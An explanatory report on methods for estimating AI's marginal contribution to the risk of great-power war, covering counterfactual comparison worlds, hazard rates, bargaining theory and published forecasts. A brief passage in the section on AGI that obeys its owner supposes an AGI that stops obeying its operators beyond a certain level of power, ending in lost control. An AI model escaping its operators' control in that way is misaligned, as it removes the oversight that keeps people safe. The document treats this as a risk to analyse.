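# Methods for modeling AI's marginal contribution to the risk of great-power war

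## What is being estimated, and the concepts the methods share

A great-power war is direct armed conflict between two or more of the world's strongest states. Analysts in international relations and AI governance have begun to ask how much AI adds to the chance of such a war, and most focus on the United States and China. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) say this work has grown since Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. They observe that nearly all of it concerns great powers, because a clash between nuclear-armed adversaries seems the most likely way for a war to become a global catastrophe.

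AI's marginal contribution to the risk of great-power war is the probability that such a war breaks out within some period in the actual world, minus the probability that one would break out over the same period in a world without AI or without some specified part of it. The imagined world is the no-AI counterfactual, and the answer can depend heavily on which part of AI the analyst removes. A war over Taiwan in which both sides flew autonomous drones would add nothing to the difference if it would have broken out anyway. The difference may also be negative. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists several ways advanced AI might make war less likely, including easier monitoring of arms-control agreements and fewer decisions distorted by misperception.

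No dataset directly measures the difference AI makes to the risk of great-power war. Great-power wars are rare, and nuclear-armed great powers have not fought one another in a war since 1945. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) gives nuclear deterrence much of the credit for the absence of total war between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Great power conflict*, a research profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also considers the spread of democracy, trade and international institutions as explanations, and concludes that the peace has not yet lasted long enough to tell a lasting change from good luck. A few writers maintain that human-level AI has already arrived, as Rendall and colleagues note, but most place it in the future, so nobody has observed how states behave when a rival has it. History can therefore inform an estimate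 of the risk without AI, but an estimate of the risk with AI has to come from theory, analogy and judgement.

### The terms

Estimates of the risk of great-power war may differ because they cover different events. There is no standard list of great powers and no standard threshold that separates a war from a skirmish. 80,000 Hours counts the United States, China, Russia and India as great powers, and requires at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the next great-power war uses the ten largest military spenders instead, and one way for a conflict to qualify is occupied territory together with 250 casualties. Another Metaculus question, on a third world war, requires more than ten million deaths. These definitions also determine which past conflicts count. Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another on their disputed border in 2020, and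 both countries have nuclear weapons. That clash is excluded only because it falls below the threshold for a war. American and Chinese troops fought on a large scale in Korea from 1950, which counts as a great-power war if China is considered a great power at that time.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Definitions differ in how capable the people used for comparison are. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, require the system to match or exceed humans. Rendall and colleagues require it to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, which developers would presumably achieve later. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds people in all strategically important domains. Hendrycks, Schmidt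 and Wang (2025) similarly define it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". ASI remains a theoretical possibility.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would come from feedback, in which AI systems help with AI research that produces better systems, which then help more. Developers can also run as many copies as their hardware allows. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues reply that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement, production and daily use. Speed also matters for war. Levy suggests in *Preventive War* that leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will rise may take the pace of the rise as a clue. A rapid shift in power also leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or reach an agreement.

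A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the leader militarily or politically. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* names three ways ASI might bring one about: the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world economically, invent new weapons, or undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (their second-strike capability). *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, defines the loser's position fairly concretely, treating China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party has lost power or the country has ceased to be a great power.

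ASI might not give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, so an estimate that depends on such an advantage needs a separate probability that ASI would provide it. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find every submarine and mobile launcher or to build a leak-proof missile defence, and that even ASI would struggle to overcome those countermeasures (his essay on AGI and the nuclear revolution appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). Others expect espionage to erase any lead before its owner can use it.

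### From a yearly rate to a horizon

Published figures for the risk of war cover different periods, and the hazard rate puts them on a common scale. It is the chance of war per unit of time, given that none has yet occurred. Write *h* for the yearly rate and *T* for the number of years. In a very short slice of time the chance of escaping war is one minus *h* times the length of the slice. Multiplying the chances for all the slices in *T* years gives exp(−*hT*), the probability of peace throughout, and the probability of at least one war is the rest:

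P = 1 − exp(−*hT*)

If *h* were 1% a year (an invented rate) and *T* ten years, *hT* would be 0.1, exp(−0.1) about 0.905, and P 9.5%. Adding up ten years of 1% would give 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts twice any decade in which war would have broken out twice. 80,000 Hours instead multiplies together the chances of avoiding war in each year and subtracts the result from one. With a 1% chance of war each year, this gives 9.6%. No estimate of war risk is precise enough for the difference between 9.5% and 9.6% to matter.

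The formula can also convert a probability over a known horizon into a constant yearly rate, *h* = −ln(1 − P)/*T*. This makes a forecast to 2035 comparable with one to 2100, provided that both count the same kind of war.

The weak point is the assumption of a constant rate. As 80,000 Hours concedes, the real risk changes over time and one year is not independent of the next. When the rate varies, the analyst replaces *hT* with the sum of the yearly rates, so very different histories can have the same total. In another invented case, nine years at 0.5% and one year at 5.5% sum to 10%, which gives the same 9.5% probability as ten years at 1%. This matters for AI because much of the added danger might fall in a short window when one country seems about to pull ahead, and a ten-year figure would conceal that window. Some methods represent AI as a risk multiplier, the factor by which it raises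 or lowers *h*. A multiplier of 1 means no effect.

### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

A hazard rate measures how often wars start but not why, and an analyst needs to know why to judge whether AI would change the rate. Much of the work on AI and war takes its account of the causes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon began with the puzzle of why wars recur even though they destroy lives and wealth whoever wins. Both sides should prefer to agree beforehand on roughly what the fighting would have settled and avoid those losses.

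Fearon illustrates the point with two players who must divide $100. If they agree on a split, they keep their shares. Otherwise they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. An explanation of a war between rational states therefore has to identify what kept them from reaching a bargain in that range, not just show that they were hostile or that one was growing.

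One answer is private information. If each player feels certain to win, fighting looks worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can give both of them that much. Two rational players with the same evidence could not both be certain, so at least one must know something that the other does not. Each side has reasons to bluff or to hide what it knows, so talking may not resolve the disagreement. On the eve of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought victory almost assured, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew much better what its army could do, but telling the Russians would not have helped. They had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

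States can keep much about their AI secret. Delaney observes that satellites can show roughly how much data-centre capacity a country has, but that it is far harder to learn from outside which algorithms the machines run and what the resulting systems can do.

The other answer is a commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side has secrets and both agree exactly on who is stronger today and who will be stronger in ten years. The rising state would promise not to exploit its later strength, in the hope of avoiding an attack while it is still weak, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. The declining state may then prefer to fight while its odds are good. In Fearon's version, it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, and need not expect an attack. Bargaining models express this reasoning as an inequality between the expected shift in power and the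 costs of war.

Delaney thinks that ASI makes the commitment problem unusually severe because, by definition, no one could punish a country with a decisive strategic advantage for breaking a treaty. A rival might willingly accept another country's ASI if it could be sure of sharing the benefits and keeping its sovereignty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could provide that assurance. It finds that this is hardest when adversaries are very confident that the United States would both gain such an advantage and abuse it, and more manageable when they are unsure.

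The two mechanisms can have opposite policy implications. Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House volume, argues that faster development could improve stability because most of the danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are prone to miscalculate. Her argument concerns information. If commitment is the main problem, a faster shift in power is more likely to raise the risk than lower it. An analyst's choice of mechanism therefore partly determines whether a quick takeoff appears to raise or lower the risk.

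Fearon's scheme has limits that carry over to models built on it. He treats each state as a single rational actor, and sets aside leaders who misjudge because of bias or who benefit from a war while others bear the harm. He also allows a third explanation for war, disputes over things that can't be divided, but finds it less convincing; Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) raises a more difficult problem for anyone estimating the probability of war. Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is therefore close to explaining why a coin landed heads. If he is right, bargaining theory can identify the situations in which war is possible, but the probability of war in those situations has to be estimated another way.

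### Preventive, preemptive and inadvertent war

A preventive war is one a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. According to Levy, Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly because Russia was completing the Trans-Siberian railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur. A preemptive war is one a state starts because an attack seems imminent. The usual textbook case is Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force in June 1967. Inadvertent escalation leads to a war that no leader chose at the outset, through an accident, a misreading or an action whose effect someone misjudged. This nearly happened on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when an American U-2 reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect it, but the pilot corrected his course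 before they met.

Writers sometimes confuse "pre-emptive" and "preventive" attacks. Delaney, for example, uses "pre-emptive" for an attack meant to keep a rival from ever reaching ASI, which is preventive. The confusion is old, and the foreword to a US Army monograph by the strategist Colin Gray criticizes officials and many analysts for it. The safest way to distinguish the two is by the attacker's motive, which is fear of an imminent attack in pre-emption and fear of a stronger rival some years off in prevention. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, traces the preventive motive to leaders' perceptions of decline, so a mistaken belief about a rival's AI could create that motive as well as a correct one.

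A single war can fit more than one of these categories. Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to illustrate private information, Levy uses it to illustrate a shift in power, and they can both be right. The First World War appears in the literature under all three headings. Levy points to German leaders who wanted to block Russia's rise. Fearon argues that a widespread belief in the advantage of striking first left less room for a settlement once the crisis was under way. Others cite it as the classic war that nobody wanted, a reading that the historian Fritz Fischer and his followers reject. Levy therefore prefers to treat prevention as a motive, one cause among several, rather than as a separate type of war. An estimate that assigns a probability to each route and adds them up risks counting the same war twice.

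### Inputs and outputs

Baseline methods apply a risk multiplier to a historical hazard rate to estimate the probability of war over a chosen horizon with and without AI. A chained decomposition multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, each conditional on the steps before it. Kempkey and colleagues, for example, multiply the rate of smaller wars by the probabilities that great powers become involved on opposing sides, that the conflict escalates, and that attempts to calm it fail. Bargaining models use the expected shift in power, the odds of victory and the losses from fighting to derive a condition under which a state would gain by attacking, which must still be converted into a probability. Models of belief use what leaders think AI can do, rather than what it can actually do, to identify when those leaders would act. Methods that condition on AGI assign a risk of war to each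 of a range of arrival dates and takeoff speeds, then take a weighted average. Models of inadvertent escalation combine the frequency of dangerous incidents with the chance that any one of them gets out of hand to estimate a hazard rate.

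## Choosing the world without AI, and the sign of AI's effect

### Three comparison worlds

To estimate how much AI adds to the risk of war, an analyst must first decide how much AI the comparison world has. In one such world, AI stays at its present level. In another, it keeps improving but never reaches AGI. In a third, the AI boom never happened, so the United States never restricted chip exports to slow Chinese AI, and Taiwan's chip industry is worth less.

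Holding AI at its present level isolates the effect of future progress, which a government needs to know if it is considering a slowdown. The risk of war in that world would still change, because armed forces would spend years learning to use the systems they already had. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national-security leaders, suggest that users of AI may be where factories were with early electricity, when owners merely replaced their central source of mechanical power with it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told them that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. The present level also changes over time, so estimates from 2024 and 2026 hold different systems fixed.

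Using a world without AGI as the baseline isolates the effect of AGI itself. AGI's contribution is then roughly the chance that it arrives during the period multiplied by the rise in risk if it does. For example, a 30% chance and a rise of five percentage points, both invented figures, give 1.5 points. This calculation leaves out wars caused by fear of AGI. Karl Mueller argues in the Perry World House volume that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, so a state might attack to stop an AGI project that was never going to succeed. If leaders expect AGI in both worlds, such wars occur in both and drop out of the difference. The analyst therefore has to specify whether leaders in the world without AGI still expect it.

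Comparing the actual world with one that had no AI boom gives the broadest but most speculative measure, because the analyst has to imagine how years of investment, trade policy and military planning would have gone differently. The table uses invented figures to show how much the estimated effect can depend on the choice of comparison world. It assumes a 12% probability of a great-power war within ten years in the actual world.

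| Comparison world | Probability of war there (invented) | AI's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays at its present level | 10% | +2 points |
| AI improves but never reaches AGI | 11% | +1 point |
| The AI boom never happened | 13% | −1 point |

With these figures, AGI adds one point to the risk, other future progress adds another, and the AI that already exists, together with everything it has led to, subtracts three. One analyst could therefore correctly say that AI adds to the risk and another that AI reduces it, because they are using different comparison worlds. A published forecast of war may not describe any of these worlds, since the forecasters probably already had AI in mind.

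### Total and direct effects

AI influences war partly through the policies and economic changes it brings about. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and these controls are themselves a source of friction. Future policies could go much further. In the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on safety standards, enforced by measures from remotely switching off hardware to embargoes and, in extreme cases, the threat of military action. Brundage expects such a regime to make a catastrophe less likely, but a threat of force could lead to war.

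Taiwan is harder to assess because AI's effect there could go either way. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and demand for AI has made its factories more valuable. That gives China more reason to want control of them, but also more to lose from a war, which would probably wreck them. Export controls reduce that potential loss because Chinese firms already cannot legally buy many of the best chips. The United States also has a stronger reason to defend Taiwan, which might deter an invasion or turn a local war into a great-power war. Most of the dispute would remain without AI, since China's aim of annexing Taiwan long predates the AI boom. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) describes growing concern that China may use force or coercion to achieve that aim.

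The total effect of AI includes all these consequences. The direct effect leaves them out by holding export controls and Taiwan's industry as they would have been without AI. Write P(*a*, *c*) for the probability of war, where *a* is 1 if AI exists and 0 if it does not, and *c* is 1 if the controls and the chip industry are as they are now and 0 if they are as they would have been without AI. Then:

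Total effect = P(1, 1) − P(0, 0)

Direct effect = P(1, 0) − P(0, 0)

Indirect effect = P(1, 1) − P(1, 0)

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. In the table, P(1, 1) is 12% and P(0, 0) is 13%. If P(1, 0) were 10%, also an invented figure, the direct effect would be −3 points, the indirect effect +2 and the total −1. AI itself would then lower the risk of war, but the policies and rivalries surrounding it would offset most of that reduction. A government reviewing its export controls would need to know the indirect effect, which the total does not show.

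P(1, 0) is the weak point because the world it describes may make little sense. An American government could have allowed the AI boom without restricting chip exports, but a boom that did not make Taiwan's factories more valuable is much harder to imagine. An analyst can avoid the problem by treating only export controls as a separate step and counting Taiwan's greater value as part of AI's direct effect.

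### Wars that would have come anyway

Suppose that a dispute over AI triggers a war in 2030, and that without AI the same two countries would have fought over territory in 2034. The war is overdetermined, meaning that another cause would also have led to war. AI adds a war if the period studied ends in 2032 but none if it ends in 2036, even though the dispute over AI started the war that took place. Counting wars with an AI trigger would therefore overstate AI's marginal contribution and miss any wars that AI prevented.

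In this example, AI brought a war forward by four years, an effect that the difference between two probabilities at a fixed date captures poorly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI doubles the hazard rate from 1% to 2% a year. Over ten years, the probability of war rises from 9.5% to 18.1%, a difference of 8.6 points. The difference is 25 points over 70 years but only about five over 300 years, because war has become nearly certain with or without AI, even though AI still doubles the danger in every year of peace. The effect is clearer in the average wait for the first war, which falls from 100 years to 50. An analyst who suspects that AI mostly affects timing should report the years of peace lost as well as the probability of war by the end of the period.

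### Ways AI could raise the risk

Analysts disagree about the sign of AI's effect as well as its size. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* supposes, as a rough first guess, that powerful AI might be as likely to cut the risk tenfold as to raise it tenfold. It calls even this alarming because the yearly risk seems fairly low now, which leaves much more room for it to rise than to fall. If the rate were a hypothetical 0.5% a year, the two outcomes would be 0.05% and 5%, and their average would be about 2.5%, five times the starting rate. This result depends on measuring changes as multiples; an analyst who thought a fall of 0.4 percentage points as likely as a rise of 0.4 would find no increase on average. Improving on these assumptions requires examining the mechanisms by which AI could affect the risk.

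Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examined six ways AI could lead to war in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. As RAND summarises it, a military or economic advantage could tempt leaders into aggression, and fear of a rival's advantage could prompt a preventive attack. AI could also reduce the loss of lives and equipment in war. Economic upheaval might lead rulers to deflect anger at home by attacking abroad. Military AI might act in ways nobody intended, and AI advisers might give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

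The four researchers consider these scenarios unlikely to trigger a major war directly. They argue that leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, that nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and that institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures limit the danger further. These arguments are evidence that each route is improbable, but weaker evidence that AI's marginal contribution is small. If the risk of war without AI is small, an unlikely route can still increase it by a large fraction. The researchers' judgement also does not rule out indirect routes. For example, AI could make a war over Taiwan more likely by raising the value of the island's factories.

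A shift in power is most dangerous when the declining state can see it coming and still has time to act. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in submarine detection tenfold. Detection would then advance by a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had made its first deployment. A country that relied on hidden submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack would have good reason to worry long before 2040.

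The danger is smaller if AI's military advantage turns out to be modest. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that this advantage is easy to overstate. Opponents in war avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have ended with the attacking army cut off. An AGI might have identified the best gamble available, but that gamble could still have failed. Weisiger adds that peer opponents would destroy advanced weapons quickly, so the pace of resupply would limit what AGI could do. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* likewise warns that a partial advantage in AI will not make a quick victory predictable.

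Research on specific kinds of combat suggests that AI will have mixed effects. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND team led by Burdette expects AI to improve the search for hidden forces but also to help armies deceive the searchers. The team thinks cyber defence may also benefit in the long run. These findings make a decisive advantage from a much more capable ASI a poor default assumption, though they don't rule it out. Weisiger also recognises that his case for calm works only if leaders accept it.

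AI can create new uncertainty about how strong states are. Because states can keep much of their AI secret, Kreps, in the Perry World House volume, fears a repeat of the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply unsure of one another. Even the owner of an AI system may not know its strength because, as Pruet and colleagues point out, a model can fail a task with little computing time and succeed when given far more.

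Observation can reduce this uncertainty. Kreps suggests using published test results and estimates of computing use, and Delaney argues that a country with spies inside its rival's leading AI project would know a good deal about that project's abilities and plans. But more knowledge does not always make war less likely. Uncertainty raises the risk when it makes both sides overconfident, but it can also lower the risk by making a potential attacker cautious. A state that is unsure whether its rival is close to AGI may hesitate to attack, and proof that the rival is close could remove that hesitation.

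Military AI may speed up decisions and leave people less time to judge whether an attack is real. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own. The effect reverses if AI speeds up the collection and checking of information but people still decide when to respond, because they then have longer to think.

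If machines take the losses, leaders may find war easier to start. Experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues warned of "riskless warfare" with fewer political consequences. The evidence for this is weak so far. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation at the RAND School of Public Policy, found that the use of robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. Moral arguments influenced opinion most. Public opinion is only one restraint on a government, however, and people may respond differently to a real war. Experience in the field has not made war look easy either. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that air power failed in the war on Iran even with AI's help.

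Cheap weapons can lower the risk of war if they help defenders more than attackers, raising the cost of attacking relative to defending. Weisiger notes that both sides in Ukraine responded to drones with targeted jamming and simple netting, and he expects well-supplied defences that use advanced AI to become even harder to break. Uncrewed weapons might also make small clashes easier to contain, since a government that has lost a drone faces less pressure to retaliate than one that has lost a crew.

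### Ways AI could lower it

**Better intelligence and prediction.** Kreps hopes that AGI could show leaders the consequences of their choices before they act, such as how sanctions would affect their own economy or whether a blockade would lead to escalation. Rivals could keep separate systems but use common methods for testing assumptions and reporting results, so that both governments worked from similar forecasts. Some historical evidence suggests that transparency helps. *Spying from Space* (Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke, 2021) reports that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to take part in militarised disputes with heavy casualties.

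Better prediction may leave two great powers with as much private information as before. A rival that can predict a state's actions will offer it a worse bargain, so each has reason to hide more, bluff more and act less predictably. Military strength is also hard to predict and easy to misrepresent. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori showed in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008) that states that begin with no secrets may deliberately create some, for instance by arming at an unpredictable level. A weak state may be unable to match these countermeasures, so prediction could do more to prevent wars between strong and weak states than wars between great powers.

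Some things also remain unpredictable in principle or in practice. Fearon points out that if a general chooses between attack plans by tossing a coin in private, no AGI can know the choice before the order goes out. He doubts that AGI could ever predict whether the United States and China will fight in a given year, because too many small interactions affect the outcome. Prediction could even raise the risk of war if it revealed where a rival kept its nuclear weapons. It would not stop a ruler who wanted a war to suppress dissent at home and who might gain from it whether or not his country won.

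AI might improve warning and crisis management by helping people distinguish a real attack from a false alarm, monitor compliance with treaties and draft compromises quickly. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* also suggests AI judges that both sides trust. The American and Chinese leaders laid some political groundwork in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons (RAND, *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*).

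The same tools could make a crisis worse. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems can overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots. Different countries' systems might also give conflicting assessments, and each government would probably trust its own. The effect could also change over time. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* links the risks that countries will take with AI in nuclear forces to the technology's progress and to beliefs about that progress. A warning system might do harm in its early years, when commanders trust it too much, and become useful once they have learned its faults.

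**Deterrence by a clear leader.** A state with a clear lead in AI may be safe from attack because its rivals have no prospect of winning, but much depends on which state leads. A weaker challenger can do little if the strongest country pulls further ahead, whereas an established power about to be overtaken has a motive to attack and may still have the strength to do so. The United States was in that position in the late 1940s, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive attack, but American leaders held back because of the likely consequences.

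Nuclear weapons complicate this mechanism. Fearon argues that even a state without AGI could resist coercion over its vital interests if it could still destroy some of its opponent's cities, so a lead in AI might give little power to coerce such a state. The probability of war is also an incomplete measure, because it would fall if a rival surrendered without a fight, however bad the result was for its people.

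AI could make countries much richer and so give them more to lose by fighting. How much this lowers the risk of war depends on whether war would destroy the gains. In Fearon's game, two players divide $100 and fighting costs each of them $20. Both prefer a split to fighting if each gets between $30 and $70, a range equal to 40% of the prize. If AI doubles the prize to $200 but fighting still costs $20 each, fighting is worth $80 to each player, and the acceptable range runs from $80 to $120, only 20% of the prize. If the costs double as well, the range returns to 40%. Growth that war would ruin, such as income from fragile chip factories and cross-border trade, therefore does more to prevent war than growth that a victor could seize intact.

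### AGI that obeys its owner

One argument about aligned AGI, meaning AGI that does what its owner wants, combines several of these mechanisms. Such an AGI seems at first to make war more likely. Its owner could copy it almost for free and might hope to keep the fighting in cyberspace, and so would expect to lose less in a war. AGI could also hide inside a rival's radar or communications, so neither side could verify a promise not to attack.

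The conclusion is nevertheless that aligned AGI would not greatly increase the chance of war. One state may gain a lead that its rivals cannot challenge if AI improves very quickly, while slow improvement would keep rivals roughly level and give them less reason to strike. States would compete mostly over the quality of their AI, and Samuel Huntington argued in 1958 that arms races over quality are less likely to end in war than races over numbers, partly because one breakthrough can change which state is ahead. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe add that cyberattacks and drone swarms may favour attackers at first but defenders later, once both sides have built up enough for defenders to close the gaps in their defences. Conflict might then consist of constant low-level sabotage, which most definitions of great-power war would exclude.

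This reasoning is most convincing after one state has won the race or several have drawn level. It applies much less to the months before, when a rival might see a decisive lead coming and fear that it could never recover. A fast rise would also leave each side badly informed about the other, and secrecy would make a miscalculation more likely.

A further objection to the assumptions is that developers, not states, build AI, and people at rival companies are often friends with no wish to harm one another. The reply is that a project approaching AGI would control so many resources that its government would take charge of it, or the project would become something like a government itself. A more serious objection is that an AGI might obey its owner only up to a certain level of power. Operators in a race would have reason to go past that level, patching visible faults as they went, because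 they would fear being overtaken by a rival. The main danger would then be losing control of the AGI, which an estimate of the probability of war would not capture.

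## Multiplying a baseline risk

The simplest way to estimate AI's marginal contribution is to combine all the ways it might raise or lower the chance that a great-power war starts into one number, the risk multiplier, and multiply the hazard rate of a world without AI by that number. The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose a baseline, the probability P of a great-power war over *T* years in the no-AI counterfactual.
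2. Convert it to a yearly hazard rate, *h* = −ln(1 − P)/*T*.
3. Choose a risk multiplier, *m*.
4. Calculate the probability of war with AI over the period of interest, *N* years: 1 − exp(−*mhN*).
5. Subtract the probability without AI over the same period, 1 − exp(−*hN*).

The arithmetic takes a minute. Choosing the baseline and the multiplier is harder, and the multiplier is almost always a matter of judgement.

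### Where baselines come from

80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war at about one in three over roughly the next 30 years. Stephen Clare, who wrote the profile, thinks any figure between 10% and 50% for the coming decades is reasonable. He stresses that most such wars would not be a third world war, which he considers much less likely.

A one-in-three chance of war over 30 years leaves a two-thirds chance of peace. If the hazard rate is constant, it equals the negative natural logarithm of two-thirds (0.405) divided by 30, or 1.35% a year. Over ten years, that rate gives a 12.6% chance of war. Dividing one in three by three gives 11%, which is too low because the first war is more likely to fall in the first decade than in the third, by which time it may already have happened.

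Analysts estimate baselines from past wars, statistical models and forecasts. Levy and another political scientist, Joshua Goldstein, each count about two general wars per century over the past 500 years. That is 2% a year, which 80,000 Hours converts into about an 80% chance of at least one more this century. But Levy counts a war as general only if it involves at least two-thirds of the great powers and causes more than 1,000 battle deaths per million people. A war between China and India that killed 1,000 soldiers in a year would meet the threshold used by 80,000 Hours but fall far short of Levy's. The 2% rate may therefore understate how often great powers fought smaller wars in the past. It may still overstate today's risk if nuclear weapons have made leaders more careful.

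A statistical model can allow for the possibility that the world changed after 1945. In *How likely is World War III?*, Clare (2022) weighs two hypotheses. One is that the risk of a major war has stayed at 2% a year, which would give a 21% chance of going 77 years without one. The other is that nuclear deterrence, trade and other changes have made peace durable, which would make such a long peace much less surprising. He starts with 65% confidence in constant risk and 35% in durable peace. After he accounts for the peaceful years since 1945, his confidence shifts to 35% in constant risk and 65% in durable peace, and the combined forecast is a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2100. Starting with 80% confidence in constant risk raises the forecast to 55%, and starting with 40% lowers it to 35%.

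The profile also uses this method to get a 22% risk by 2050. A constant rate that produced 45% over 77 years would produce only 19% over the first 27. The difference probably arises because the method mixes a high rate with a low one. If the high rate is the true one, war will probably come early, so each further year of peace is evidence for the low rate and reduces the estimated annual risk.

Forecasts are another source of baselines. The profile quotes several Metaculus forecasts from 2023 and a survey in which the Project for the Study of the 21st Century asked 50 experts about wars in the next 20 years. Clare distrusts the survey because its report does not identify the experts or explain how the organisers obtained their answers. The table converts some of these figures to yearly rates.

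| Basis | Event | Published figure | Yearly hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical frequency | General war | Two per century | 2% |
| Clare's adjusted frequency | Major great-power war by 2050 | 22% | 0.9% |
| Overall judgement of 80,000 Hours | Great-power war within 30 years | One in three | 1.35% |
| Metaculus, March 2023 | Third world war before 2050 | 20% | 0.8% |
| Metaculus, June 2023 | US–China war before 2035 | 17% | 1.6% |
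| Survey of 50 experts | US–China war within 20 years | 10% | 0.5% |

The two rates for a war between the United States and China differ by a factor of three. A forecast for that pair also leaves out every other pair of great powers. In June 2023 Metaculus gave a 19% chance of war between China and India before 2035 and a 20% chance of one between the United States and Russia before 2050. If the three wars were independent, their yearly rates would add up to about 4.3%. They are not independent, since one crisis could lead to more than one of them, but even with complete overlap the combined rate would be at least 1.8%, the rate for China and India alone. So the one-in-three estimate is lower than the profile's forecasts for pairs of countries would suggest, unless smaller clashes count as war in the question on China and India.

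Some widely quoted percentages are shares of survey respondents, not probabilities. Improve the News' *Will There Be World War III* lists an Atlantic Council finding that 40% of respondents to a 2025 survey expected a world war within a decade. An analyst who mistook this for a 40% probability would get a hazard rate of 5.1% a year. But the 40% counts respondents who think a world war is slightly more likely than not the same as those who are certain of one.

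### Why the multiplier goes on the hazard rate

Suppose an analyst takes a one-in-three chance of war over 30 years as the baseline and assumes, for illustration, that AI triples the risk. Tripling the probability makes war certain, and quadrupling it would give an impossible 133%. Tripling the hazard rate instead raises it to 4.05% a year, which gives a 70% chance of war over 30 years.

There is a shortcut for this calculation. Multiplying the hazard rate by *m* raises the probability of peace to the power *m*:

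P with AI = 1 − (1 − P without AI)^*m*

The chance of peace in the example is two-thirds. Cubing it gives 8/27, or about 30%, so the probability of war is about 70%. A larger multiplier moves that probability closer to 100% but never above it.

When the risk is small, multiplying the probability of war gives nearly the same answer as multiplying its rate, or hazard. Over longer periods the two answers diverge, which can mislead an analyst who gets a multiplier by asking experts how much more likely AI makes war. If an expert says "twice as likely" about a 30-year risk of one in three, the risk becomes two in three, which requires a hazard multiplier of 2.7. The same answer about a single year implies a multiplier of almost exactly 2, so the question has to state the period.

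### AI is already in the figure

The tripling example mistakenly treats one in three as the risk without AI. 80,000 Hours mentions AI's potential to upset the balance of power and then bases its estimate on "these considerations, along with forecasts and statistical models". The estimate therefore already includes AI's effect, and multiplying it by a factor for AI counts that effect twice.

It is unclear how much of the one-in-three chance comes from AI. The current profile lists AI among the considerations, but *Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights*, which Clare posted when he launched the profile in 2023, gives the same chance in nearly the same words without listing AI. Perhaps Clare already had AI in mind in 2023, or its effect was too small to change a round figure, or nobody recalculated.

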